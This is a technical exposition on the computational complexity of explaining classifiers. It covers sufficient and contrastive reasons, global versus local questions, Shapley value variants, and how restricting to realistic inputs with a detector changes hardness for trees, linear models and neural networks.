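A linear model is a network without hidden layers, so comparing the last four columns shows how hidden layers affect complexity. They make the local check harder, and they raise the local minimum-size question from P to Σ₂ᵖ-complete and local redundancy from coNP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete. The global forms of these three questions are coNP-complete with or without hidden layers. For necessity, hidden layers make only the global form harder.

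Linear models and deep networks may not be equally hard to explain in practice, even though their global questions fall in the same complexity classes. When the weights are small whole numbers, the three global questions become easy for linear models but remain coNP-complete for multilayer networks, so hidden layers make these questions harder too.

### Hitting sets, locally and globally

Hitting sets also connect sufficient reasons with contrastive ones. At a given input, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive reason. If it missed one, none of the features in that contrastive reason would be fixed, and changing them could change the output. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), the subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {3} and {1,2}, so the smallest sufficient reasons are their smallest hitting sets, {1,3} and {2,3}.

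Bassan and colleagues prove a global counterpart, in which the smallest set that hits the local contrastive reasons of all inputs is the smallest global sufficient reason. In the lending rule, pooling the subset-minimal contrastive reasons of every applicant gives {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. A hitting set must contain features 1, 2 and 3 to hit the single-feature sets, and those features also hit the larger sets, so the smallest global sufficient reason is {1,2,3}.

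For every function defined on all binary inputs, each larger set in the pooled list contains a single-feature set that is also in the list. If the features of a contrastive reason are changed one at a time, the output must flip at some step, and the feature changed at that step is a contrastive reason by itself for the input just before it. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in general, but for the pooled list it only requires collecting the single features. A local list may contain {1,2} without containing {1} or {2}, so finding a smallest hitting set can still require choosing between features 1 and 2.

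The theorem is correct, but Bassan and colleagues illustrate it with an incorrect example. They describe a function whose contrastive reasons across all inputs are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and they give {2,4} as the smallest global sufficient reason. No function on all binary inputs has this list of contrastive reasons, because the list contains no single-feature sets. The list also has four smallest hitting sets, {1,4}, {2,4}, {2,5} and {2,6}, which contradicts their uniqueness theorem.

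The duality also holds with the roles exchanged. Global contrastive reasons are the sets that share at least one feature with every local sufficient reason. These explanations cover all inputs but need not be unique. In the lending rule, the smallest members of the pooled list are {3} and {1,2}, so {1,3} and {2,3} are both minimum-size global contrastive reasons.

### How many verifier calls it takes

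A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies some condition throughout a region of inputs, or to find an input that violates it. Given a verifier that always answers correctly, greedy deletion finds the smallest global sufficient reason of a network with n features in n calls. For a single input, the same method also takes n calls, but it finds a subset-minimal reason that may be far from the smallest. Under the usual complexity assumptions, no polynomial number of calls is always enough to find a smallest local reason.

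Each global call to the verifier solves a larger problem than a local call, so the total computation depends on more than the number of calls. For a local check, the verifier fixes the features in S at known values and looks for values of the other features that change the output. For a global check, it is given no input and has to compare two copies of the network that share the same values for the features in S. To test one binary feature, for example, it sets that feature to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, then looks for shared values of the remaining features that make the outputs differ.

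Doubling the network can require much more computation. Each ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, so a network with h such units has up to 2ʰ on/off patterns, and two copies have up to 2²ʰ. Verifiers use bounds to rule out most patterns without trying them, but this works less well when the inputs cover the whole domain, because fewer units are certain to stay on or off.

A global sufficient reason is a two-safety property, meaning that refuting it takes a pair of runs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) deals with such properties across a network's inputs.

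The 2025 study by Bassan and colleagues gives running times for local explanations on three image classifiers. Their method speeds up greedy deletion by merging units that behave alike. The resulting smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's output. If a set is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails the check on the smaller network, the program tests the counterexample on the original. If the counterexample doesn't hold there, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The table shows the average time per image over 100 images.

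| Images | Pixels | Original network | With merged units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 208 s | 122 s |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

On the original networks, this comes to about 0.25 to 23 seconds per pixel. Network size alone does not explain the range. The traffic-sign network has roughly 0.6 million weights and the object network about 4.2 million, yet explaining a traffic sign took more than ten times as long. Anchors, a sampling method without a guarantee, took about a second or less per image, but at most a quarter of its explanations were sufficient.

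Even these times are for an easier problem than finding a strict sufficient reason, which must hold for any values of the free pixels. Here, each free pixel could change by at most 0.01 from its original value, or 0.001 for the object images. For the digit network, raising this limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219 and the average time from 53 seconds to 110.

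The study includes no global explanations, so we can't tell from its running times whether the global question's theoretical advantage holds in practice. A global explanation has the practical advantage of being computed only once per model. If each global call took a thousand times as long as a local one, computing the global explanation would take about as long as explaining a thousand images individually.

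### Does the ease come from the definition?

One can object that the global question is easier only because its answer, which may list nearly every feature, is so uninformative. Bassan, Huang and Katz criticized the definition on this ground, and an example from Simas illustrates the problem. A decision tree classifies digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Fifteen of the blocks are needed to preserve its predictions on all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, but eleven are enough for the 510 distinct inputs in the held-out data.

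The objection is a sound criticism of global sufficient reasons as summaries, but a long reason can still be hard to find. In the hardness proof for linear models, the smallest reason contains either all n + 1 features or all but one, and deciding which solves subset-sum. Leaving out a single feature can also matter to the user. Bassan and colleagues point out that a common definition calls a classifier unbiased if all protected features, such as gender, are globally redundant. A list of all the other features is then informative, even if it is long.

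We can also test the objection by changing what "global" means and asking for an absolute sufficient reason, a partial list of values that forces a class. Bassan and colleagues trace the idea to a 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. In the lending rule, "x3 = 0" forces a refusal, and so does "x1 = 0 and x2 = 0". Approval follows from "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1" or from "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1". These explanations are short but no longer unique.

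For networks, deciding whether there is an absolute reason with at most k values is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The question has the Σ₂ᵖ form because it asks whether there is a partial list of at most k values such that every completion belongs to the class. The function built from ψ proves hardness. To force output 1, a list must set at least one feature in each of the m pairs to 1. A list with only m values therefore picks exactly one feature per pair, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

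For linear models, the same change of definition makes the global question solvable in polynomial time, as is finding a smallest reason for one input. An algorithm can find a shortest list by fixing the features with the largest weights first, each at the value that favours the class, until the sum is certain to be on the right side of the threshold. In the model 3a + 5b + 8c + y with threshold 13, setting c and b to 1 forces output 1, but fixing any one feature alone does not.

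With absolute reasons, the difference in complexity between local and global minimum-size questions disappears in both kinds of model. The smallest absolute reason for a class is the smallest local sufficient reason that any input in that class has, so the extra quantifier ("there is an input") merges with the existing "there is a set". A global sufficient reason must instead work from every input, which makes it unique. For decision trees, the absolute question is in NP because a proposed reason can be checked quickly against the leaves. The construction from ψ does not show that the question is NP-complete, since writing a formula as a tree can take exponentially many leaves.

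## Counts and Shapley values, where the two are often equally hard

One extreme case can sometimes settle a yes-or-no question about sufficiency, but a count depends on every completion, so counting for one input can already be as hard as counting for all inputs. Bassan and colleagues found no gap in difficulty between the two counts in any of their three models. Both are easy for decision trees and hard for linear models and multilayer networks. Shapley values, which score each feature by averaging over many partly fixed inputs, show a similar pattern, but part of the agreement results only from how the global score is defined.

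### Counting for one input and for all

Fixing the salary and the credit record, {1,3}, in the lending rule (x1 OR x2) AND x3 leaves 4 completions for each input. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), all 4 preserve the approval. The global count covers 16 inputs with 4 completions each, or 64 pairs. The eight inputs with a bad record contribute 32 preserved outputs, and the four with a clean record and a salary contribute 16. For the four with a clean record but no salary, the verdict depends on the guarantor, so 2 of 4 completions preserve it, which adds 8. The total is 56 out of 64. The strict global check only rejects {1,3}, while the count also gives its failure rate, one pair in eight.

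For a linear model, the local count is the number of selections of free weights that keep the sum on the correct side of the threshold. Computing it is a counting version of subset-sum, the problem that made the strict global check hard but not the local one.

Counting over all inputs instead of one does not raise the complexity class. The global count counts pairs of a starting input and a completion. Two runs of the model are enough to check each pair, so the global count is in #P, like the local count.

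It is also no easier, as the case with no fixed features shows. If A of the 2ⁿ inputs have output 1, the number of pairs with equal outputs is

A² + (2ⁿ − A)².

For the lending rule this is 6² + 10² = 136. From 136 alone, we can solve for A and get either 6 or 10. We can tell which is right from the linear form of the rule, x1 + x2 + 2·x3 ≥ 3. Flipping every feature of an input gives an opposite input, and their two sums always add up to 4. They can't both reach 3, so at most half of the inputs are approved, and A is 6. The same reasoning works for every linear model, so a fast method for the global count would also give us a fast way to count the inputs that a linear model accepts, which is a #P-complete problem. The global count is just as hard for multilayer networks, because they can represent linear models.

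Both counts can be computed efficiently for decision trees because the leaves divide the inputs into groups that are easy to count. For the local count, an algorithm adds up the completions that reach each leaf with the right label. For the global count, it does the same for pairs of leaves with the same label, skipping pairs whose paths disagree on a fixed feature.

These results concern exact counts. Random sampling estimates either share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, from about 18,500 completions or pairs, however large the network is. But sampling can't distinguish a share of 100% from one with a single exception among 2¹⁰⁰ completions, so it can't provide a strict guarantee.

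### Shapley values on the lending rule

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its members. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method (2017) treats the features as the team and the model's output as the payoff. It needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected output when the features in S keep their values from the explained input and something else replaces the others. The Shapley value of feature i is

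φᵢ = Σ(S without i) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The difference in the second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to the set S. The weight in front is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value of i is thus its average marginal contribution when we fix the features one at a time in random order.

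For the applicant (1,1,1,1), we replace each missing feature with an independent fair coin flip. With nothing fixed, the probability of approval is 3/8. Fixing the salary raises it to 1/2, and then fixing the record raises it to 1. The envelope, feature 4, never changes the probability, so we can leave it out and list the six orders of the other three features.

| Order of fixing | Salary (x1) | Guarantor (x2) | Record (x3) |
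|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

The three values add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's output, 1, and the average output, 3/8. Shapley values always add up to this difference. A complete local explanation, meaning all the values for one input, is therefore enough to work out the average output over all inputs and from it a global count, which here is 6 approvals out of 16.

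### What replaces a missing feature

Three common variants of SHAP differ only in the value function:

- **Conditional:** v(S) is the average output over inputs from the distribution that agree with the explained input on S.
- **Interventional:** v(S) is the average output when the missing features take their values from a randomly drawn input, whether or not that input agrees on S.
- **Baseline:** v(S) is the output when the missing features take their values from one fixed reference input.

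The conditional and interventional values are equal if the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose the data contain only two applicants, (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,0), so everyone with a clean record applied by post. For the first applicant, the interventional variant gives the record 1/2 and the envelope 0. The conditional variant gives them 1/4 each, because the envelope is as informative as the record, even though the rule ignores the envelope. The baseline variant with the reference (0,0,0,0) gives the record 2/3, the salary and the guarantor 1/6 each, and the envelope 0.

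### How the distribution changes the difficulty

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, studied the conditional variant for single inputs. With independent features, they proved, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from the sum property. For the other, they change the probabilities of the features. If a feature has its value from the explained input with probability p, they raise this to (p + z)/(1 + z) for some number z > 0. With E_z for the expected output under the new probabilities,

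(1 + z)ⁿ · E_z[f] = v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + ... + vₙzⁿ,

where vₖ is the sum of v(S) over all sets of k features. For the lending rule without feature 4, the right side is 3/8 + (7/4)z + (5/2)z² + z³. The coefficient 7/4, for example, is the sum 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/4 for the three single features. Evaluating the left side at n + 1 values of z gives enough linear equations to find all the coefficients. Doing this once with feature i set to 1 and once with it set to 0 gives the Shapley value of i, without going through the 2ⁿ sets.

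With independent features, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, because the expected outputs of these models are easy to compute. Computing Shapley values is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, which map a weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. It is #P-hard even for logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit, when each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

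The difficulty comes from applying a threshold to the sum. If the model returns the sum 3a + 5b + 8c + y, a fair coin flip for a has mean 1/2, so the Shapley value of a is 3/2 when a is 1 and −3/2 when a is 0. This simple relation no longer holds once the sum is thresholded. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves a corresponding split for models that apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. If each feature has a fixed number of possible values, computing local Shapley values takes polynomial time when the model outputs the sum but is #P-complete when it outputs a class. When a model that outputs a class has small whole-number weights, dynamic programming makes both the Shapley values and the local completion counts easy to compute again, provided it also counts the selections that produce each attainable sum. This method does not extend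 to general neural networks.

Dependence between features can make the conditional variant hard even for trivial models. In a naive Bayes distribution, one feature influences all the others, which are independent of each other once its value is known. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard under such a distribution, even if the model returns only that one feature's value.

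With an empirical distribution, a finite dataset in which each row has equal weight, one pass over the rows gives the model's average output. But the conditional variant needs an average for every set S of features, taken over only the rows that agree with the explained input on S. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that adding up, over all sets, the effects of excluding the other rows is #P-hard, again even for a model that returns a single feature. So, under the usual assumptions, no correction could make TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for trees, compute exact conditional values on a dataset in polynomial time.

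The interventional variant avoids the problem because it keeps every row. Each row serves as the reference input for one baseline value, and the interventional value is the average of these baseline values. For a decision tree, each baseline value is easy to compute.

### A global score that is often zero

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared local and global scores across the three variants. They define the global score of a feature as its average local value over inputs x drawn from the distribution D:

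Φᵢ = E(x ~ D)[φᵢ(f, x)].

Positive and negative values cancel in this average. In the conditional and interventional variants, the average is exactly zero for every feature, model and distribution, as long as D also supplies the replacement values. In the conditional variant, v(S) averaged over all inputs equals the model's average output for every S, so adding a feature to S doesn't change v(S) on average.

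For the interventional variant, the average of v(S) is the expected output on a hybrid input that takes the features in S from one random input and the rest from another. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change this expectation, so v(S) has the same average as v of the set of features outside S. The average gain from adding feature i to a set S therefore equals the average loss from adding i to the set of all features except i and those in S. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel, and the average Shapley value of feature i is zero.

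Only the baseline variant gives an informative global score under this definition. If the reference is (0,0,0,0) and all 16 applicants are equally likely, the lending rule's global scores are 5/24 for the record, 1/12 each for the salary and the guarantor, and 0 for the envelope.

Local and global baseline scores on a dataset are equally hard to compute, up to a factor of the number of rows. The global score is the average of the rows' local scores. Conversely, the global score of a one-row dataset is that row's local score, so a fast method for computing global scores would also compute local scores quickly.

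Marzouk and colleagues also prove polynomial-time results for hidden Markov models, distributions that generate features one after another as an unobserved state changes. Independent features and finite datasets are special cases. The proofs use weighted automata, which read the features in order and multiply one matrix per feature. Expressing the model, the distribution and the Shapley weights as weighted automata replaces the sum over exponentially many sets and inputs with a product of matrices.

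The table combines their results, those of Van den Broeck and colleagues, and the cancellation above. "Hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists under the usual assumptions. The simple models are decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that output a number. The complex ones are sigmoid networks, recurrent ReLU networks (which process a sequence step by step) and tree ensembles that vote on a class.

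| Variant and distribution | Simple, local | Simple, global | Complex, local | Complex, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline; dataset or hidden Markov | P | P | Hard | Hard |
| Interventional; all three kinds | P | Always 0 | Hard | Always 0 |
| Conditional; independent features | P | Always 0 | Hard | Always 0 |
| Conditional; dataset or hidden Markov | Hard | Always 0 | Hard | Always 0 |

Marzouk and colleagues conclude that global scores are often tractable despite the extra average over inputs. For the baseline variant, this is a substantive result. For the other two variants, the global score is easier to compute than the local one wherever the local one is hard, but only because the local values cancel in the average and the global score is always zero. Averaging absolute values would avoid the cancellation, and over a dataset that average is easy to compute whenever the local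 values are. They do not study such alternatives.

### Why networks are hard even against one reference input

The baseline variant uses no distribution when explaining a single input, but it is still hard for networks. The proof uses weighted voting, in which a motion passes if the votes in favour carry enough weight. Deciding whether a voter is a dummy, meaning that their vote never changes the result, is coNP-complete.

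The earlier linear classifier with sum 3a + 5b + 8c + y is such a vote. For the input (1,1,1,1) and the reference (0,0,0,0), the baseline values at threshold 13 are 1/2 each for b and c, while a and y are dummies with value 0. At threshold 14, a and y have value 1/12 each, and b and c have 5/12 each. The hybrids of this input and reference cover all 16 possible inputs, so a feature's local value is positive exactly when the feature is relevant to the whole function. Marzouk and colleagues build sigmoid and recurrent networks that simulate these votes.

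For tree ensembles that vote on a class, they encode a logical formula made of m clauses, which are small conditions that must all hold. One tree per clause votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature is 1, and m − 1 other trees always vote no. A yes majority therefore requires all m clauses to be true. If every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference, the extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether that value is positive is therefore NP-hard, even though each tree is tiny.

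*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines which structural feature of a network makes Shapley values hard to compute. It studies the interventional variant for binarized networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all −1 or 1. Computing exact values is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width, the number of units per layer, is held constant. The exponent may grow with the width unless each unit also needs only a small number of active inputs to switch on.

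One method converts a narrow network into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that together represent one enormous table. It combines this chain with a similar one for the input distribution to build a third chain, which encodes the Shapley values of every feature at every input. Extracting the values for one input takes a sequence of matrix products, which parallel processors can compute quickly. This compact third chain holds all the local explanations for the network, including positive and negative values that would cancel in an average over inputs.

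## Restricting the question to realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to preserve the output for every setting of the free features, including settings that would never occur. Suppose a model distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1, and we fix the pixels along the left side of a 0. The other pixels can take any values, so the resulting images include static, halves of other digits and pieces of cat photographs. If the model labels even one of these images as a 1, the fixed pixels are not a sufficient reason, even if they preserve the output for every image that a person would recognize as a digit. The explanation then needs more pixels only to rule out images that the model will never receive in practice.

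Allowing unrealistic inputs can also make contrastive reasons too small. If turning a few pixels into noise flips the output, those pixels form a contrastive reason, even if no real digit differs from the original in that way.

Both problems disappear if only in-distribution inputs are considered, that is, inputs of the kind the model is meant to process. But this restriction also changes how hard explanations are to compute. For smallest sufficient reasons, the global question is no longer easier than the local one.

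### Adding a detector to the definitions

A detector π is a second model that returns 1 for in-distribution inputs and 0 for all others. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, use one to restrict the local definitions. With a detector, a set S is sufficient at x if

∀z: π(x on S, z elsewhere) = 1 → f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x),

and it is contrastive if

∃z: π(z on S, x elsewhere) = 1 and f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x).

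Counts of completions likewise include only those that the detector accepts. If it accepts everything, the original definitions return.

In the lending rule, (x1 OR x2) AND x3, suppose employers never hire anyone with a bad credit record. The detector then rejects the 4 of the 16 inputs that combine a salary with a bad record. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), the salary alone is now a sufficient reason, because it guarantees a clean record. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons change from {1,3} and {2,3} to {1} and {2,3}. The credit record alone is no longer a contrastive reason, because changing only the record would combine a salary with a bad record, which the detector rejects. The salary has to change too, so the contrastive reason becomes {1,3}.

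Restricting the question to realistic inputs affects the size of the smallest reasons in the same way for every model. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) prove that every subset-minimal sufficient reason contains one that is subset-minimal under the restriction, provided the explained input is itself realistic. A set of features that is sufficient for all completions is also sufficient for the realistic ones, and some of its features may then be unnecessary. The smallest sufficient reason therefore never gets larger. Every restricted contrastive reason contains an unrestricted one, so the smallest contrastive reason never gets smaller.

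A shorter reason can still be less intuitive. Yu and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1, with background rules that make a and b equal to 1 whenever c is 0. For the input (1,1,0), {c} is then a sufficient reason for the output 1, even though c = 0 is the only value in the input that counts against that output.

Restricting the inputs can also increase the number of minimal reasons for an output. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, trained a decision tree to recognize tic-tac-toe games that X has won. One winning board had 8 minimal reasons with no constraints. It had 11 after they ruled out squares holding both an X and an O, and 46 after they also required the numbers of Xs and Os to fit alternating turns. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and a square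 with an O, and no Xs. This reason is valid given the rules of the game, but we learn more from it about tic-tac-toe than about the tree.

Any guarantee of this kind depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector mistakenly accepts even one absurd image that the model labels differently, an exhaustive search will find that image, which invalidates every reason whose pixels it shares with the original. If the detector rejects a real image, a reason may include too few pixels to guarantee the model's label for that image. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing realistic inputs can be harder than the original classification task, and they treat π as an approximation.

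### The detector can be the hard part

Amir and colleagues prove that a question restricted to realistic inputs is at least as hard as the same unrestricted question about the class of models used to detect those inputs. If the detector is a neural network, then a restricted question about even a simple model, such as a decision tree, is at least as hard as the unrestricted question about neural networks.

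A fast method for restricted explanations would also explain any network g at any input x without the restriction. Let the classifier f return 1 at x and 0 everywhere else, and let the detector accept exactly the inputs where g's output differs from g(x). This detector is either g itself or its negation. Every accepted input differs from x, so f returns 0 on all of them. A set is then contrastive for f with this detector exactly when it is contrastive for g alone. The same equivalence holds for sufficient reasons and for counts.

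The proof requires the classifier's class to contain the functions that single out one input, and the detector's class to contain the negation of each of its members. The theorem as printed swaps these conditions, but the proof in the appendix uses them as stated here. Trees, linear models and multilayer networks satisfy both, so the mistake does not affect the results for them.

In this proof, the detector rejects x, the input being explained. A neural detector can accept x too without changing the result, because x is never a completion with a different output.

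The table shows how a neural detector affects the computational difficulty of questions about one input. "Smallest change" is the problem of deciding whether changing at most k features can flip the output.

| Question | Tree alone | Tree, neural detector | Linear alone | Linear, neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | NP-c | P | NP-c |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c | P | Σ₂ᵖ-c |
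| Count of completions | P | #P-c | #P-c | #P-c |

With a neural detector, all three questions are as hard for trees and linear models as they are for multilayer networks. Complexity increases most for linear models, where the smallest sufficient reason question goes from P to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For multilayer networks, the questions stay in the same complexity classes, because running a detector adds a computation to each completion but no new quantifier.

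The problem remains even if we only want a subset-minimal reason. Greedy deletion finds one quickly for a decision tree alone, but adding a neural detector makes each deletion check coNP-complete.

### Merging the classifier with its detector

If the classifier and the detector can be merged into a single model g, existing methods can explain g without any restriction. The merged model must give every rejected input the same output as x, so that a rejected input can neither spoil a sufficient reason nor count as a change. This means

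g = f OR (NOT π) if f(x) = 1, and g = f AND π if f(x) = 0.

Gorji and Rubin had already used the first form for sufficient reasons. They also showed what happens if rejected inputs get the opposite output, using a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from a head injury. Five of its clinical variables, such as age group, are categorical, and 25 yes-or-no features encode them. A possible patient has exactly one feature set to 1 for each of these variables. For one patient with a favourable prediction, ignoring this constraint gives a reason with four features, and the merged model has a reason with three. Treating impossible patients as unfavourable cases leaves only one reason, which must include all 25 of these features to establish that the patient is possible.

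Amir and colleagues call a class of models self-aligned if a model and a detector from that class can be merged into a single model of the same class in polynomial time. Multilayer networks are self-aligned because two networks can run side by side and feed their outputs into an extra layer. For trees, the construction attaches a copy of the detector to the leaves of the classifier, then removes any test that an earlier test on the same path has already settled. The size of the merged tree is at most about the product of the two original sizes. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a tree with a tree detector is therefore NP-complete, as it is for a tree alone.

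They claim the same for free decision diagrams, but the construction fails there because branches can merge, so paths that have tested different features may lead to the same node. Two small diagrams can together encode 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a formula of three-variable clauses true. Each occurrence of a variable in the formula gets its own feature. One diagram goes through the clauses and checks that each is true, while the other goes through the variables and checks that all copies of each have the same value. An input that both accept gives a solution. If one diagram is the classifier and the other the detector, finding a realistic change that flips the output is therefore NP-hard, although it is easy for a single diagram.

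Linear models can't absorb a linear detector either, unless P equals NP. The earlier model, for example, has the sum 3a + 5b + 8c + y and threshold 14. Suppose the detector accepts inputs with a sum of at least 13. At the input (1,1,1,1), the sum is 17. Without the detector, turning off c is enough to flip the output. With the detector, that change is ruled out because the new sum, 9, is too low to be realistic. A realistic flip needs a sum that is below 14 but at least 13, so it must be exactly 13, which requires turning off a and y.

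In general, the flip exists exactly when some of the weights add up to a target, which is the subset-sum problem again. Amir and colleagues use this to prove that the smallest-change question is NP-complete for a linear model with a linear detector. The detector in their published proof mistakenly rejects a sum equal to the target, but lowering its threshold slightly fixes this, and the result holds.

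The same example shows that checking a single set is hard. If no features are fixed, the output is guaranteed exactly when no selection of weights adds up to the target. The local sufficiency check, which is easy for a linear model alone, is therefore coNP-complete with a linear detector. The global check is coNP-complete with or without the detector, so once a linear model has one, its local check is no longer easier than its global check.

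### Several minimal reasons for all realistic inputs

Amir and colleagues study only questions about one input. Their definition has a natural global version, in which S is a global sufficient reason if any two accepted inputs that agree on S have the same output. The results about this version, below and in the next subsection, are derived from the definition rather than quoted from a paper.

Without a detector, every function has only one subset-minimal global reason. With a detector, even a function of two features can have more than one. Let f = x1, and let the detector accept only 00 and 11. Then {1} and {2} are both global sufficient reasons, because x1 and x2 are equal on every accepted input. The empty set is not sufficient, so both are minimal. The earlier proof of uniqueness fails because changing 00 into 11 one feature at a time goes through 01 or 10, which the detector rejects.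 Neither feature is relevant, since flipping just one of them in a realistic input never gives another realistic input. The smallest global reason is therefore no longer the set of relevant features.

Minimal global reasons can also differ greatly in size. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a model that returns its last feature, which a constraint ties to the others. With 21 features, x21 is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. One minimal global reason is {21}. The other is the remaining twenty features, all of which are needed because any one of them may bring the count to ten. Greedy deletion returns the set of twenty if it tries removing x21 first, and {21} otherwise. Without a detector, the order made no difference to the global result.

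When inputs are restricted, finding the smallest global reason can involve a choice among hitting sets. For example, a function on all binary inputs cannot have the contrastive reasons {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, but a function on restricted inputs can. Suppose the detector accepts only the input with six zeros and the three inputs made by switching on one of these sets, and f is 1 only at the all-zero input. Then {1,4}, {2,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are all smallest global reasons.

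The uniqueness theorem still holds under some restrictions. In the head-injury example, all combinations of categories are possible, and the constraint comes only from encoding each category as several yes-or-no features. If each category counts as one feature with several values, every combination is realistic and there is only one minimal global reason. This also works for other constraints if the features fall into groups that do not constrain each other and each group counts as one feature. Grouping helps little with images, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other across the whole picture.

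### How the global question loses its advantage

A suitable detector can turn the question about one input into a question about all realistic inputs. For any model f and input x, let the detector accept only x and the inputs whose output differs from f(x). Then x is the only accepted input with its output. If two accepted inputs agree on a set S but have different outputs, one of them must be x. So S is globally sufficient on the accepted inputs exactly when no input with a different output agrees with x on S, which is the definition of a local sufficient reason for x without a detector.

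For the lending rule, the detector for applicant (1,1,1,1) accepts that applicant and the ten refusals. The minimal global reasons are then {1,3} and {2,3}, the same as the applicant's original local reasons.

Finding the smallest restricted global reason is therefore at least as hard as finding the smallest local one. If f is a multilayer network, another network can serve as the detector, so the restricted global question is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. It is also in Σ₂ᵖ, because the question is whether there is a set of at most k features such that every two accepted inputs that agree on those features have the same output. The restricted global question is thus Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whereas the unrestricted one is only coNP-complete.

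If f is a tree, the detector can be a tree too. It is a copy of f that accepts at leaves whose label differs from f(x) and rejects at the others. The one exception is the leaf that x reaches, where a chain of tests accepts only inputs whose remaining features match x. This adds at most n tests, so the question is NP-hard. A proposed set of features is still quick to check. Each pair of a classifier leaf and an accepting detector leaf describes a group of realistic inputs, and the set fails if two groups have different outputs and no feature in the set separates them. The restricted global question is therefore NP-complete for trees, whereas the unrestricted one is in P.

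With a neural detector, the global question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the classifier is a tree or a linear model. The classifier only has to return 1 at x and 0 elsewhere, while the detector accepts x and the inputs where a network g gives a different output from g(x). The table compares the minimum-size question in all these cases.

| Classifier and detector | One input, unrestricted | All inputs, unrestricted | One input, restricted | All inputs, restricted |
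|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, tree | NP-c | P | NP-c | NP-c |
| Tree, neural | NP-c | P | Σ₂ᵖ-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c |
| Linear, neural | P | coNP-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c |
| Network, neural | Σ₂ᵖ-c | coNP-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c |

The local and global questions are equally hard in every row of the restricted columns, whereas either can be harder in the unrestricted columns.

The detector in this proof is artificial, since it accepts only one input with the same output as x. A detector trained on real images would accept many images of every class, and the theorem does not establish how hard the global question is for such a detector. But uniqueness, which made the global question easier, already fails when two features always have the same value, as is common in real data. In many images of digits, for example, several corner pixels are always blank together.

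Some differences between local and global questions remain under this restriction. Checking whether a feature is necessary for one input is still easy, requiring only an extra run of the detector, but the global version is still coNP-complete for multilayer networks.

### Preferring reasons that cover more inputs

When f = x1 and the only realistic inputs are 00 and 11, {2} is a valid explanation even though the model does not use feature 2. A restricted sufficient reason can therefore reflect a correlation in the data rather than anything the model computes. The conditional variant of SHAP had the same problem when it assigned importance to the envelope in the lending rule.

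Cooper and Amgoud try to filter out such reasons by comparing their coverage, the set of realistic inputs that share the fixed values. One of their examples has two features, being a woman and being pregnant, and a model that returns 1 if either holds. Every pregnant person in the example is a woman. For a pregnant woman, each feature alone is a sufficient reason, but "is a woman" covers every input that "is pregnant" covers, as well as women who are not pregnant. Cooper and Amgoud discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and some more, so they discard "is pregnant".

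This filter can remove a very large number of explanations. In the example with 21 features, when every feature is 1, any ten of the first twenty features form a minimal reason. That gives 184,756 minimal reasons, and {21} is one more. Only {21} survives the filter, and feature 21 is the only one the model uses. But if two reasons cover the same inputs, as {1} and {2} do when the only realistic inputs are 00 and 11, coverage can't show which feature the model uses. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping one reason from each such group, and their definition allows it to be any of them.

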